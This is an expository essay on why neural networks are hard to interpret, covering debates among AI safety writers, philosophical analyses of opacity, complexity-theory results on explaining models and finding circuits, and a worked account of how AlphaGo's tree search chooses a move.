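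Wentworth conceded more to an argument about how systems compute their answers, which he said he at least partly accepted. Programs that use Bayes nets (diagrams like Pearl's) usually combine the local probabilities with a fixed, known inference algorithm, whereas a neural network's weights can carry out almost any computation that training favours. Discovering that a network was running a known inference algorithm on an enormous Bayes net hidden in its weights would be a large advance, even if nobody could read the hidden net. People who build a Bayes net have that knowledge of the algorithm from the start.

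Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Wentworth's post but thought its title was too strong. In a comment, he argued that if a task takes 5 unlabelled parameters in a probabilistic program and 5,000 in a neural network, the network is obviously harder to interpret. But if it takes a trillion in the program and a quadrillion in the network, he argued, nobody can interpret either, and it is misleading to dwell on the difference. He suggested that the title should have said that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

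A model of that size would be hard to understand even if every part were labelled. If a Bayes net had a billion boxes, each with an accurate hundred-word description, reading the descriptions at 250 words a minute would take about 3,700 years of full-time work. But a researcher in probabilistic programming pointed to the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz, which are large models of physical objects, light and the spread of disease. They may be too complex for any one person to understand, but people built them and revise them as they learn more, much as developers do with the Linux kernel.

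People wrote those programs, though, and Wentworth conceded that, at equal size, the problem is much worse when a learning process generates the structure. He still defended his original claim. Nobody can hand-code a logic system that does what deep learning does, he argued, so a logic system that matched it would also have to learn its structure. That is a fair defence of a claim about logic and probability, but his concession matters more when comparing neural networks with conventional programs. If he is right, a trained network is harder to understand than a hand-written program of the same size, and the reason is that training produced it. The lamp network, whose weights were picked by hand, is consistent with this.

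### Whether the source code would mention tyres

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn doubted that a program could learn in a more readable form than a neural network. Brains consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, and so do the artificial systems with the broadest abilities. Researchers spent decades on specialised programs for vision, speech and translation, and networks overtook them within a few years. 1a3orn admits that this doesn't prove intelligence must be built from such units. But among systems that are, matrices may be the easiest to study, because a computer works through them in a fixed order and stores every weight as a number that anyone can copy. Biological neurons fire at scattered times, and measuring the strength of even one connection between them can take a lot of work.

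According to 1a3orn, the difficulty comes from what the network has learned about. A network trained on images builds up detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. But people write about an enormous range of things, both real and imaginary, and any model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have to represent that range. 1a3orn expects such a model would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its design.

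In Brooks's terms, this complexity would be essential. Nobody can test 1a3orn's prediction directly until somebody builds a different kind of model that predicts text equally well. There is some indirect evidence that part of a network's complexity is accidental. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 95% of a network's weights with only a small loss of performance, so the subject matter can't have required all of them. But he notes that 5% of a million weights is still 50,000, far too many to read.

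In 2025 Byrnes asked what Yudkowsky had hoped for in place of the matrices. He argued that if the source code of a readable AI contained facts such as that tyres are usually black, programmers would have to type in an unrealistic number of them, and the code would become inscrutable anyway because the world is complicated. Otherwise, the code would have to define an algorithm that learns the facts by itself. That algorithm could be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, which is still hard to understand.

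The most promising answer was that learned facts could have a readable format even if nobody writes them by hand. The learning algorithm might store its results as "concepts" of a known type, each with a known job, even if there were a billion of them. One module would turn sense data into beliefs, a known algorithm would update them, and another would choose actions. Engineers could then prove properties of the whole system without reading every belief.

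Databases show why a format like this would be valuable. Nobody reads every record in a national vehicle register, but a clerk can look up the colour of one car, correct it, and be confident that no other car's colour has changed. A neural network has no such record about tyres for its developers to open. 1a3orn mentions that researchers have altered a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, so at least some facts in a network can be changed. But finding where to make such a change is a research problem.

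Another answer was to separate what an AI believes from what it wants. People could then accept an unreadable model of the world, which may be unavoidable in a system that knows more than they do, as long as they could read its goals. But a goal such as "keep people safe" depends on what the system takes "people" to mean, and that would be in the unreadable part. Yudkowsky, in an essay on MIRI's site, raises the related difficulty that nobody knows how to use rewards and sense data to direct a system at particular things in the world.

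Some of the people who answered Byrnes thought inscrutability had always been inevitable. In the 1980s, builders of expert systems tried to write down knowledge as definitions and rules, but failed. Cyc, a decades-long project to encode common sense in this way, fell far behind systems based on linear algebra. One commenter argued that a system that takes in many numbers, weighs them against each other and outputs probabilities is bound to be something like a giant matrix. Others still hoped to restrict how engineers build such systems, as happens with secure software. The failures of the 1980s are evidence against writing facts down by hand, but they are weaker evidence about whether a program could learn facts in a readable format.

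### Five properties, one at a time

Facchini and Termine find a "received view" in technical work on explaining AI that opacity is a by-product of a system's inner complexity and its sub-symbolic nature, meaning roughly that its parts don't stand for things the way words do. But a system could have one of these properties without the other. Søgaard tried to separate them, along with three others, by examining five properties: size, continuity (the network works with numbers that can take any value in a range), non-linearity, instrumentality (nobody has defined what the parameters mean) and incrementality (training uses small batches of data in a particular order). He considered whether each property alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque (experts can't explain its outputs) or training-opaque (they can't explain how it got its parameters).

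He tests a property by adding it to a model that everyone can understand and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. He doesn't take properties away from a network instead, because a network may be opaque for more than one reason, and removing only one would leave it opaque. He starts with a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier. The classifier estimates from past examples how strongly each feature points towards each answer, and combines the estimates as if the features were independent. In a spam filter, one of its numbers might be the share of past spam that contained the word "prize".

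| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Non-linearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

Continuous values are the easiest explanation to dismiss. Naive Bayes also uses continuous probabilities, and a rule such as "taller than six feet and older than fifteen" is easy to follow even though height and age are continuous.

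To illustrate the effect of size, Søgaard imagines a classifier that decides whether film reviews are positive. In a 50-word review, four positive words might outweigh two negative ones. In a 100-word review, eight might outweigh four, and as reviews get longer, there are soon more relevant words than anyone can keep in mind. Each parameter is still easy to explain from the training data, because it is a statistic that a person could work out by counting. Søgaard's table therefore lists size as leading to inference-opacity but not to training-opacity.

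The number of parameters is a poor measure of size, though. A network with ten inputs, three layers of a thousand units, one output, and no biases or ReLUs has 2,011,000 weights. But a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a computer can quickly multiply the whole network out into ten weights, one for each input. ReLUs are non-linear and prevent this, because different inputs switch different units to zero. Non-linearity therefore matters more than its row in the table suggests.

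Søgaard argues that non-linearity does not make a network hard to understand, because people handle it every day in things like tax systems and decision trees, which have thresholds. He gives an easy-to-follow function with two thresholds, which returns *x* when *x* is at most 15, 4*x* + 3 when it is between 15 and 30, and 12*x* + 19 when it is above 30. He says that a longer sequence would be hard to trace because of its length, so he again attributes the difficulty to size.

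But the difficulty can grow much faster than the length. The expression 2·ReLU(*x*) − 4·ReLU(*x* − ½) uses two units, and as *x* goes from 0 to 1 it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it ten times, each time to the previous result, takes twenty units and produces a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. This zigzag is regular enough to describe in a sentence. If the weights were irregular, there might be no such sentence, and someone who wanted to know the behaviour everywhere would have to work through up to 1,024 cases. Søgaard attributes the opacity of neural networks to size, though he acknowledges in a footnote that depth creates more interactions and lets a network do with few parameters what a shallow one would need exponentially many for.

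Søgaard's argument about undefined parameters is the least convincing of the five. He compares a hidden unit to a compound quantity such as mass, which is volume times density, and says that a small decision tree with "mass" at one of its nodes is still transparent. But people already know what mass is. A fairer test would add a node such as "0.4 times age minus 0.03 times resting pulse is above 12". A person could still follow the tree and explain each output in terms of the arithmetic, but nobody could say what the quantity is for. By Lipton's standard of decomposability, the tree would be less interpretable, though barely bigger. Whether it is still transparent therefore depends on which kind of understanding the reader wants, and Søgaard's definition of inference-opacity favours the kind that comes from following the arithmetic.

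According to one argument, how a network got its weights can't affect how hard it is to see what the weights do (its inference opacity). Training normally starts from random weights, and there is a tiny chance that these would exactly match the weights of a trained network. The two networks would then be identical and equally inference-opaque, although only one had been trained. Incremental training can still make a network training-opaque, meaning that nobody can say where its weights came from. Even a network with only two parameters is training-opaque if thousands of examples nudged each of them in a random order that nobody recorded.

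Developers could record the order of the training data and the starting weights and, in principle, replay the training. Søgaard agrees that the training history would then be accessible. But adjusting a million weights over a million batches makes a trillion changes, and a complete list of them would be like the mountain of tape in Weinberg's example of the glass of water.

One objection is that Søgaard examined these properties separately, while networks have them in combination. He replies that some networks lack non-linear steps or use only two-valued parameters, and that other learning methods are also large, instrumental and incremental. One such method is the online random forest, a collection of decision trees updated as data arrives. But he specifies small forests when he calls them transparent, so the example doesn't show what happens when a method has all three properties. He says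 he has no proof that size is the only cause, and he offers the claim that no small model is inference-opaque as a bold hypothesis.

The test also relies throughout on Søgaard's judgement of whether people would find a modified model hard to follow, which he doesn't measure with actual readers. More importantly, his result doesn't support his broader conclusion that nothing about the opacity of neural networks is unique to them. He makes a good case that a decision tree with a million branches is opaque, but it could still be much easier to work with than a network with a million weights, which is the comparison Wentworth's concession is about.

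### What the network found in the data

The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that one kind of opacity is unique to deep neural networks. He distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how training changes a network in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned. He thinks how-opacity is much like the opacity of a complicated computer simulation, but what-opacity is unique to networks. People who write a simulation start with an idea of what they are simulating, and the algorithm they write contains whatever makes its inputs lead to its outputs. Training a network starts with data instead, and the network may come to rely on patterns in the data that the people training it know nothing about.

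His main examples come from particle physics. In one, physicists trained several kinds of program to recognise simulated collisions of interest. Physicists usually give such programs quantities calculated from the detector readings, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Without these quantities, the older methods did much worse, but the deep network did almost as well. It had apparently found something equivalent by itself. The physicists could recognise this because they already knew which quantities mattered, but they might not know that in a search for unknown particles.

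Another group removed information from the data one quantity at a time. For one type of hypothetical particle, the network could no longer tell interesting collisions from the rest after the group removed the reconstructed mass, so it must have been relying on the mass. For another type, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off. They learned this without tracking how the network's weights changed in training, which supports Boge's view that the two questions are separate.

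Søgaard doubts that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Researchers commonly call other learned models inference-opaque too, including large combinations of simpler models, so if only deep networks are what-opaque, what-opacity must differ subtly from inference-opacity, and he doesn't try to say how. He and Boge disagree less than it seems, because Boge mostly compares networks with simulations and traditional scientific models, while Søgaard compares them with other machine learning methods. Any method that finds patterns by itself can leave its users unsure what it found. Deep networks probably do so more often, because they depend less on people to supply the relevant quantities.

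People who write conventional programs usually know what information the programs use, because they had to choose it. A physicist who writes a collision filter by hand can list the quantities it uses, even if the program later grows too large for her to follow. A colleague who trains a network instead may get a better filter, but then have to run experiments on it to find out which quantities it uses.

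## What theory says about explaining programs and networks

Boge's physicists learned what their network was using by experimenting on it. Theoretical computer scientists study how much work it takes to answer questions about a program by any method. Some of their results apply to every program. Others compare neural networks with simpler models, such as decision trees, and show that certain questions take more computation to answer for networks.

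### Six lines that nobody can settle

Start with a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add one. Repeat until the number is 1.

```
def collatz(n):
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
```

The test `n % 2 == 0` checks whether *n* is even. Starting from 6, the program goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, then stops at 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and reaches a maximum of 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that the program eventually stops for every positive whole number. Computers have confirmed this for every starting number up to 2⁷¹, or about 2.4 × 10²¹, but nobody has proved it.

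For some short Python programs, anyone who reads Python can follow the steps, state the algorithm and say what the program is for, but nobody can say whether it always stops. A program can therefore have behaviour that nobody can predict, even if it is tiny and a person wrote every line.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If somebody claimed to have written one, called `halts`, anyone could use it to write another program, called `contrary`. This second program takes the text of a program and uses `halts` to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the prediction is that it would stop, `contrary` loops for ever, and otherwise `contrary` stops. When `contrary` is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what `halts` predicts, so `halts` is wrong in that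 case.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in the 1950s to every question about what programs compute, except questions with the same answer for all programs. Suppose somebody had a perfect method for checking whether a program computes the staircase-lamp rule. To find out whether some program P stops, they could write a second program that runs P and then applies the lamp rule, and use the method to check it. The second program computes the lamp rule if P stops, and otherwise never answers. The method would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

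These theorems only rule out a method that is right about every program. The lamp function has no loops, so it obviously stops, and a reader can work out everything else about it in a minute. Most loops in ordinary code go through a list once or have some other clear reason to end. Automatic checkers can also answer "don't know" when a case is too hard, and Turing's and Rice's theorems don't prevent them from being right the rest of the time.

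In this respect, a standard neural network is easier to analyze than a general program. One pass through it always ends, after a number of steps that depends only on its layers. A chatbot runs its network in a loop, feeding each new piece of text back in, but developers can limit the number of rounds. If a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs, a computer could in principle answer any question about its outputs by trying every combination of inputs. This would take too long in practice, because there are as many combinations as there are paths through 100 if-statements.

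### Reasons for one decision

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) gave a precise meaning to the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, which Lipton had questioned. They chose specific questions about a model's decision. For each question, they counted one type of model as more interpretable than another if a computer needs fundamentally less work to answer the question for that type. All their models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

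Suppose a bank uses the rule "approve if (income and job) or guarantor", and an applicant has all three. A sufficient reason for her approval is a set of her answers that guarantees approval whatever her other answers are. The smallest sufficient reason is {guarantor}. The set {income, job} is also sufficient, and it is minimal, meaning that removing either input makes it insufficient, since neither an income nor a job guarantees approval alone. A minimal reason can therefore be larger than the smallest one.

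The minimum-sufficient-reason question is whether some sufficient reason has at most *k* inputs. An easier version is to check whether a given set of inputs is sufficient. The minimum-change question is whether reversing at most *k* answers would reverse the decision. For this applicant, that takes two changes, such as losing both the guarantor and the job. Counting completions means fixing some answers and counting how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval. If only "income: yes" is fixed, three of the four ways lead to approval.

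Computer scientists sort such problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the model:

- PTIME: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square.
- NP-complete: a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case.
- coNP-complete: a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but it may take exponentially long to establish that there isn't one.
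- Σ₂ᵖ-complete: even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as a coNP-complete problem.
- #P-complete: the computer has to count all the solutions to a problem of the NP kind, which experts believe is harder still.

The differences between these classes depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. The best known is P ≠ NP. The decision diagrams in the table are decision trees whose branches can rejoin, and no path through them tests the same input twice.

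| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The loan rule shows where the differences come from. Written as a linear model, the rule is "approve if income + job + 2 · guarantor is at least 2". To find the smallest sufficient reason, a computer keeps the answer that contributes most towards approval, here the guarantor, and sets the others to 0. The total is still 2, so the guarantor is enough. If it weren't, the computer would also keep the answer with the next largest contribution and try again.

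This shortcut doesn't work for a tree. A tree that tests income first and then job approves the applicant without testing for a guarantor. Her path gives the reason {income, job}, which is minimal but not the smallest. A computer can quickly check any one set of inputs by confirming that no "refuse" endpoint is still reachable, but it may have to search a huge number of sets. With a network, checking even one set may mean trying exponentially many combinations of the other inputs, and there are still exponentially many sets to search.

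Counting completions is #P-complete for both linear models and networks. However, Barceló and colleagues showed that good approximations can be computed quickly for linear models but, under standard conjectures, not for networks. They also found some theoretical support for the idea that depth makes networks harder to explain. If another unproved conjecture holds, the minimum-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, when the precision of their weights is limited.

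The classes describe how the work grows as a model gets larger, so they don't compare models that do the same job. Suppose the staircase lamp had thirty switches and changed state whenever anyone flipped one. A decision tree would have to test all thirty switches on every path, so it would have 2³⁰ endpoints, or more than a billion. A chain of 29 lamp networks could do the same job with 58 ReLU units. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the tree helps little when the tree is that big.

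A computer may also quickly find an explanation that is useless to a person, such as a sufficient reason made up of 4,000 pixels. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability, and they list their reliance on worst cases as a limitation.

### Where conventional programs belong

The table supports the common view that trees are easier to explain than neural networks, but it has no column for conventional programs. The proofs show where that column would fit. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − *a*) computes "not *a*", and ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) computes "*a* and *b*". "Or" can be made from these two. A computer can therefore quickly turn any arrangement of these operations into an equivalent network. Barceló and colleagues used this conversion to prove several of their results about networks.

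Conventional code also uses "and", "or" and "not". A loop-free program with yes-or-no inputs can combine these operations in any way, so in general all four questions are as hard for such programs as for networks. Loops can make the questions harder, as the Collatz program shows. By this measure, neural networks are similar to ordinary code, while trees and linear models are unusually easy to explain because they are so restricted.

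Programmers often need to know whether they can remove an input from a system without changing its decisions, a question Simas (2026) studied in *Less Is Harder Than More*. If the program never reads the input, inspecting the code is enough to show that they can. If it does read the input, someone has to show that the input doesn't affect the decision under any allowed combination of the other inputs. For a compact arrangement of logical operations, checking this for even one input is coNP-complete.

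Simas also tested a program for recognising handwritten digits, which reads an image as sixteen blocks with four possible values each. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 test inputs, but fifteen were necessary across all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. A computer could establish this without trying them all because the program had the structure of a decision tree. Each endpoint of the tree covers a group of inputs, so the computer only had to compare the groups. People who only care about realistic images may not mind the difference if the four extra blocks matter only for strange ones.

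Even models that look readable can be hard to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) covers decision trees, sets and lists of if-then rules, and ensembles of such models that vote. For a single tree, a computer can find a minimal sufficient reason quickly. For a set of rules, the same task is coNP-hard even if every rule is short, because it can depend on whether the rules together cover every remaining case. The task is also hard for a vote among many trees, even if each tree is tiny. It becomes manageable if both the number of trees and the size of each tree stay small, but limiting only one is not enough.

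All these results require a sufficient reason to hold whatever the other inputs are, including combinations that never occur. If nobody has an income without a job, {income} is a sufficient reason for every real applicant, although it fails the formal definition. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that considering only realistic inputs can make a minimal sufficient reason harder to find. They imagine a small decision tree that tells pictures of a 0 from pictures of a 1. A computer can find a minimal sufficient reason quickly if every arrangement of pixels counts. But if only pictures of those two digits count, it also needs a way to recognise them, which may take a large neural network, and explaining the tree then becomes NP-hard.

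### One decision or all of them

The loan applicant wants to know about her own case, but a regulator may want to know which inputs the bank's program ever uses. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compared these local and global explanations in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values settle the decision for every applicant. For the loan rule, the set must include all three inputs, because each one decides the outcome for some applicant.

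For both networks and trees, explaining every decision can be easier than explaining one. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks, while finding the smallest global one is coNP-complete. For trees, the difficulty drops from NP-complete to PTIME. The global problem is easier because a model has only one minimal global reason, so a computer can discard unneeded inputs one at a time, in any order, and reach the same set. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons, and discarding inputs in the wrong order may lead to one much larger than the smallest. For a network, each step of the global method still needs a proof about the network's behaviour, which takes a lot of computation if the network is large.

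For linear models, the global question is the harder one. Suppose the weights are whole numbers, a bank approves totals of at least 1,000, and one input has a weight of 1. That input matters only if some combination of the other weights adds up to exactly 999. Deciding whether one exists is a well-known hard problem, and Bassan and colleagues used it to prove that the global question is coNP-complete for linear models, as it is for deep networks.

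This is a good reason to specify the purpose when calling linear models transparent. But a global sufficient reason is not very informative. For the bank, it lists the three inputs but not how they combine, and for an image classifier it would probably include nearly every pixel.

### The cost of finding circuits

The questions so far concern a model's inputs, but researchers who look inside networks want to know about the parts. They often look for circuits, which are sets of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard circuits are to find.

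One basic task is to find a circuit of at most *k* units that reproduces the network's output on its own. This is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit must match the network on all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that, under standard conjectures, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow.

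Some useful questions are easy to answer, though. Given one set of pictures with trees and another without, a computer can quickly list the units that respond strongly to every picture in the first set and to none in the second. Wentworth had this sort of tree detector in mind. A computer can also quickly find a circuit that works for one input and includes at least one unit it can't do without. Suppose it removes more and more units in some fixed order. The full network gives the right output and, unless the case is trivial, the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single unit changes the result. By repeatedly halving the range, the computer can find such a point in a network of a million units with about twenty tests.

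A circuit found this way may still include many units that do nothing useful. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use an example of six units that receive two inputs, *a* and *b*, to illustrate the different meanings of a "minimal" circuit. Here "odd(*a*, *b*)" is the lamp rule, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1.

| Unit | Computes |
|---|---|
| 1 | *b* |
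| 2 | *a* |
| 3 | *a* |
| 4 | odd(*a*, *b*) |
| 5 | odd(*a*, *b*) |
| 6 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its units are on. Units 2 and 3 cancel out, as do units 4 and 5, so the output is always *b*. Units 1, 2 and 3 form a working circuit. Removing any single unit breaks it, but removing units 2 and 3 together does not. Units 2 and 4 also form a working circuit, and no smaller part of it works. The smallest circuit is unit 1 alone. A researcher who found units 2 and 4 would report that the network combines *a* with odd(*a*, *b*) to recover *b*, while one who found unit 1 would report that it just copies *b*. Both circuits reproduce the output exactly, so researchers can't choose between the two descriptions by checking how well each circuit matches the output.

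Hadad and colleagues used proof software to find circuits in image-recognition networks. Each circuit's output provably stays close to the full network's output throughout a region around each chosen input. Standard methods, which rely on testing examples, found circuits that could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. Adolfi and colleagues think the hardness results help explain such failures. A popular automatic method tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those that have little effect on the output. It runs fast, so it probably isn't solving the hard problem. It may instead be finding circuits with one essential unit and many unnecessary ones.

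Researchers keep developing faster methods that aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. For example, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) requires computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that the researcher wants to connect.

Worst-case results also don't establish how hard real networks are to explain. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, yet programs routinely solve practical cases with millions of variables. Finding a small circuit for one input is NP-complete too, so researchers could translate it into a logical formula and use those programs. Trained networks might also have regular structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because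 existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't match the network. They still conclude that hardness "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models".

### Whether capable programs have to be complex

Another pessimistic argument is that nobody can build a capable program that is also simple. People support this view with a theorem Shane Legg proved in 2006 about predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each digit before they see it. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it.

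Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) showed that any computable predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least *n* minus a constant, which is the same for all predictors and all *n*. The proof resembles Turing's. For any predictor, there is a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, even though the program is only slightly longer than the predictor.

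Legg also showed that mathematicians cannot identify very powerful predictors by proof. If a formal system can express claims that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*, and proves only true ones, then above some value of *n* it can't prove any such claim. If it could prove them for arbitrarily large *n*, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of these claims, then output the predictor. The program would be a short description of that predictor, which is impossible because predictors this powerful have no short description.

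Legg's theorem shows that no short program can learn to predict every sequence that a slightly longer program can generate. Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the theory of universal AI, has used it to argue against the hope that a learning system can be very powerful and still transparent. But the sequence that a given predictor fails on is designed to contradict its prediction at every step, unlike weather records or English text. A short predictor might still do well on every sequence that people care about.

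The theorem also concerns the length of programs, and a long program can be easy to explain. A program that prints a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list, but "a list of coin tosses" is a good explanation of it. A vehicle register is complex in the same sense, and clerks have no trouble using one. Even a predictor powerful enough for Legg's theorem to apply can be easy to describe. It needs one number, *h*, which is how many programs of up to *n* bits generate endless sequences. To guess the next digit, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have produced a digit at that position. Of those *h* programs, it takes the ones that match the sequence so far and copies the next digit from the first in alphabetical order.

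This predictor eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence of complexity up to *n*. Almost all of its complexity is in *h*, which takes about *n* bits to write down, and the rest can be described in a paragraph. Nobody could use it, because no general method can compute *h* and the predictor would be far too slow. A practical system may well have to be messier, but Legg's theorem does not prove this.

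Stephen Wolfram, the physicist behind the software Mathematica, has a different reason for pessimism. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002) he argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting what they will do takes nearly as much work as running them step by step. One of his main examples is Rule 30, a cellular automaton made of a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from one black cell, it produces a pattern that looks random in places, and nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the middle cell's colour at a given step. In 2024 he applied the idea to neural networks. He compared training to building a wall from irregular stones that happen to fit, and doubted that there is usually a simple explanation of how the finished network works.

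But an irreducible system can have simple regularities. The pattern in Rule 30 spreads by at most one cell per step, so a cell a thousand places from the start will stay white for the first 999 steps. Wolfram accepts that such pockets of reducibility exist, and researchers who study networks are looking for them. Irreducibility also mainly makes long runs hard to predict. A single pass through a network is short, so engineers can run it and then study every intermediate number. They may not find a simple explanation in those numbers, but Wolfram has no proof that there isn't one.

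Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has applied irreducibility to government. If nobody can work out in advance how a complex society will respond to a new technology, lawmakers can't reliably predict the effects of their rules either. This is a good argument against detailed rules that depend on precise forecasts, but a weaker one against rules that simply set a limit. A fuse protects a house even if the electrician who fitted it didn't know which appliances people would plug in. The argument also applies to inaction, because the effects of not passing a law would be unpredictable too.

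## AlphaGo and other programs that put neural networks inside search

Some programs combine conventional code with neural networks, so an engineer can read the code but not the networks. The best-known example is AlphaGo, which the London company DeepMind built to play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A player usually has around 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts around 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

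### One move, step by step

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo chooses a move. Its policy network takes the board as input and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained this network on nearly 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, so each probability estimates how likely such a player is to make that move. The layer sizes in the paper imply that the network has about 3.9 million weights.

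The rest of the work happens in a tree search, which DeepMind's programmers wrote as conventional code. The search runs thousands of simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows one sequence of moves. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers. *P* is the policy network's probability. *N* is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, or its visits. *Q* is the average result of those simulations, treated here as a chance of winning between 0 and 1. At each step, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

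score = *Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N*_total / (1 + *N*)

*N*_total is the number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability but few visits so far. Suppose *c* is 1 and the moves in a position have had 100 visits in total, so the square root is 10. Two of the moves look like this:

| Move | *Q* | *P* | *N* | Bonus | Score |
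|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.40 | 60 | 0.40 · 10 / 61 ≈ 0.066 | 0.586 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.05 · 10 / 4 = 0.125 | 0.605 |

The search tries B next rather than A, although A has the better average and the higher probability. Three visits are too few to establish that B is worse. Against Fan Hui, DeepMind set *c* to 5 and scored a loss as −1 and a win as 1. These settings encourage more exploration than the ones in this example.

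When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network estimates the chance of winning. A much smaller and faster policy also plays the game out to the end for both sides, and the program records who won. AlphaGo then averages the two results. Suppose the simulation through B ends in a position where the value network gives 0.70 and the played-out game is a win, which counts as 1. The average is 0.85.

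The program then passes this result back up to every move on the path. B's average over four visits becomes (3 × 0.48 + 0.85) / 4, or about 0.57, and its score rises to about 0.67, so the search will try B again. If B's average had stayed at 0.48, its score would have dropped to 0.580, slightly below A's, and the search would have gone back to A.

When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because a move with only a few visits can have a high average by luck.

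### Where the search record stops

For one move that AlphaGo chose in an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues published the policy network's probabilities, the value network's estimates, the averages from the tree, the share of simulations that went through each move, and the continuation that the search visited most. Fan Hui didn't play the reply that AlphaGo predicted, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred it to his own.

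A reader can use a record like this to answer many questions about a single decision. If AlphaGo didn't make a capture that looked good, the reader can look up the opponent's most visited reply and see that the positions after it had low averages. If AlphaGo missed a strong reply, the reader can find out whether the search rarely tried it or tried it often but evaluated the result incorrectly.

Researchers can also use the record to rule out explanations. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished professional commentators. DeepMind later reported that the policy network had given the move a probability of about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo was therefore not imitating a common human move, and the search must have raised it from near the bottom of the list of candidate moves to the top.

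But someone who asks why the positions after move 37 were good will eventually reach an estimate from the value network, such as 0.62, with no explanation. The policy network's probabilities have none either. A reader can replay the fast games and count the territory at the end, but the moves in them are poor. The fast policy predicted the expert's move only 24% of the time, compared with up to 57% for the policy network.

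People also can't tell how well the networks will work together just from knowing what each one is for. DeepMind had a second policy network, trained further by playing against earlier versions of itself, that won more than 80% of its games against the first. Yet AlphaGo played better with the weaker one. The paper says this is "presumably" because people consider a wider range of promising moves, which gives the search more to choose from.

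### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

DeepMind's next programs had fewer parts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the share of visits each move had received during search, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.

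Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list three more simplifications. The network's input was just the stones on the board, without hand-designed features such as whether a move would win a particular kind of capturing race. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks. The program no longer played fast games to the end.

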